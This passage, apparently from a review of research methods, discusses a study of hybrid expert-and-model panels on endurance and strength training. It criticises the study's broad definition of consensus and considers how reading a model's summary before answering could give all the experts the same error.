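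Speed and Metwally then ran hybrid panels on endurance and strength training, and report consensus on more than 90% of items. Their definition of consensus is broad. On 94 of the 159 strength-training topics, the experts' ratings varied, but the facilitator recorded "conditional consensus" because their reasons could be reconciled. For example, two coaches might disagree about training to exhaustion because one has beginners in mind and the other experienced athletes. Recording the condition is more useful than pushing both coaches towards the middle of the scale, but it gives the facilitator a lot of power to decide what counts as agreement.

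The experts answered only once, so the study can't show whether seeing a model's answer makes people more or less likely to keep their own. It measured agreement and the variety of reasons, not accuracy.

The order of the steps probably matters a good deal in a hybrid panel. If the experts read a model's summary before they first answer, any mistake in it becomes an error they all share, and averaging their answers won't remove it. If they answer first, the organisers have an independent record and can see which experts change their answers after reading the summary, and whether the model's reasons persuaded them.
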